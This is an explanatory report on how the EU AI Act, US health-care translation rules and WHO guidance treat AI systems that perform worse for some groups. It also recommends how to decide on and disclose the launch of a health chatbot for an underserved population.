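The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit, or parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the developer's instructions to state, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The developer's technical file for regulators must give the system's accuracy for those groups as well as overall. Article 10 requires training and test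 data to suit the people the system is meant for and the place where it will be used.

Developers don't have to comply with these provisions yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. The amendment also makes testing easier. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

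Even when the provisions apply, they will not settle whether to launch. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum for any group and no limit on gaps between groups. A farm adviser or a general chatbot will usually fall outside the high-risk category. However, the European Commission explains that since 2 August 2026, developers have had to design systems, including chatbots, so that people know when they are dealing with an AI.

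Article 60 of the Act also lets developers test some high-risk systems in real conditions before putting them on the market, but participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A staged release in any country should offer similar protections.

The most specific US rule concerns translation in health care. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* applies to hospitals, clinics and other bodies that receive federal health funding. If they use machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical.

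According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), an ambulance crew with no interpreter may use machine translation in an emergency, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where the rule doesn't require a review, staff should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The guidance is not binding in itself.

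A hospital chatbot that drafts dosing advice in English and machine-translates it into Spanish would seem to need a human to review each reply, which is hardly possible in a live chat. The hospital could instead have a translator approve a fixed set of answers in advance. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that writes its answer directly in Spanish, since the guidance describes machine translation as automatic, text-based translation between languages. Even if the rule doesn't apply, the regulation separately requires the hospital to provide accurate language help.

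The rule remains in force. A federal court struck down other parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but its order affects only provisions on gender identity (Federal Register, 2026). The US health department (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination by national origin, race, age and disability.

Two other changes have weakened the legal pressure to measure gaps. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. An unexplained gap no longer breaches the department's Title VI regulations by itself, though the department can still treat it as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change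 is limited to Title VI, so the translation rule, which HHS issued under a different law, still stands. The department also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to national origin to reach people they weren't serving adequately. A hospital planning extra help for one group would face less legal risk if it based the service on language needs rather than national origin.

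The other change would remove the duty to supply model cards for AI tools in certified health software. The department's technology office (ASTP/ONC) proposed it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that the department has since made it final. Hospitals that want results for each group will then have to demand them in their contracts or run the tests themselves, and small rural hospitals are the least able to do either.

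The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise, but its advice fits the needs of group 2 better than either body of law does. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) lists inclusiveness and equity among six principles for AI. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include most current chatbots, recommends that governments require independent audits after a model is released on a large scale. The auditors should publish their findings and break down outcomes by type of user, such as age, race or disability. The guidance also recommends involving patients and health workers from the early stages of development. It sets no limit on the acceptable gap and doesn't specify when to withhold a system, so a ministry that follows it will still have to choose a launch rule.

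### Who should decide

The developer knows the system best but earns money or prestige from a launch, so it shouldn't make the decision alone. For a public service, the final decision should rest with a body that is accountable to the public and can stop the service, such as a health ministry. That body needs test results from people whose pay from the developer doesn't depend on the outcome.

Experts can estimate how often the system is wrong and what each mistake does to a patient, but they have no special authority over how group 2 should weigh a saved journey against a small risk of serious harm. Members of the group should set *k*, because they get the benefit and bear the risk. Few of them will be able to name a number, but the team can describe the choice: "Out of 100 questions, this service would give you 12 more right answers than you get now, and 8 more wrong ones. Would you want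 it?" The team should include examples of real mistakes, since eight wrong doses could do far more harm than eight missed appointments.

People in the group will disagree about whether the service should launch. If it is optional and existing help continues, those who object can choose not to use it, and a majority in favour may be enough. If it will replace the nurse, the minority can't opt out, so the team should require much broader agreement. The team should ask ordinary members even if it has a panel of community leaders, because leaders tend to have more schooling and better access to a doctor. It should include people who can't read on the panel, hold meetings where they can attend, and pay them for their time.

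### What users should be told

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is true of every group and helps none of them. Before the first answer, the service should tell people in their own language and channel:

- that they are dealing with a computer, not a person
- how often it was wrong in tests with people like them
- which questions it should not answer
- how to reach a person, and what that costs
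- how to report a bad answer

On a phone line, the message has to be short. Group 2 might hear: "This is a computer, not a nurse. When we tested it in your language, about 18 of every 100 answers were wrong. Don't use it to decide how much medicine to give. To speak to a nurse for free, press 1." The team should play the message to members of the group and ask them to explain it. The team should also update the error figure with each new model.

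Participants in a staged release also need to know that the service is on trial, who is running it, what happens to recordings of their calls, and that refusing won't affect their care. A recorded "press 1 to agree" is poor evidence of consent from someone who has never used such a service. A health worker they already know could explain the trial, but people may find it hard to say no to her, so she shouldn't be paid for each person who joins.

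Warning users about errors can't justify launching a system that fails the launch rule. The Rajasthani health workers followed more than half of the wrong advice on routine questions, and a caller who has heard that 18 answers in 100 are wrong still can't tell which ones. A warning does let people decide whether to use the chatbot and which questions to save for the nurse.
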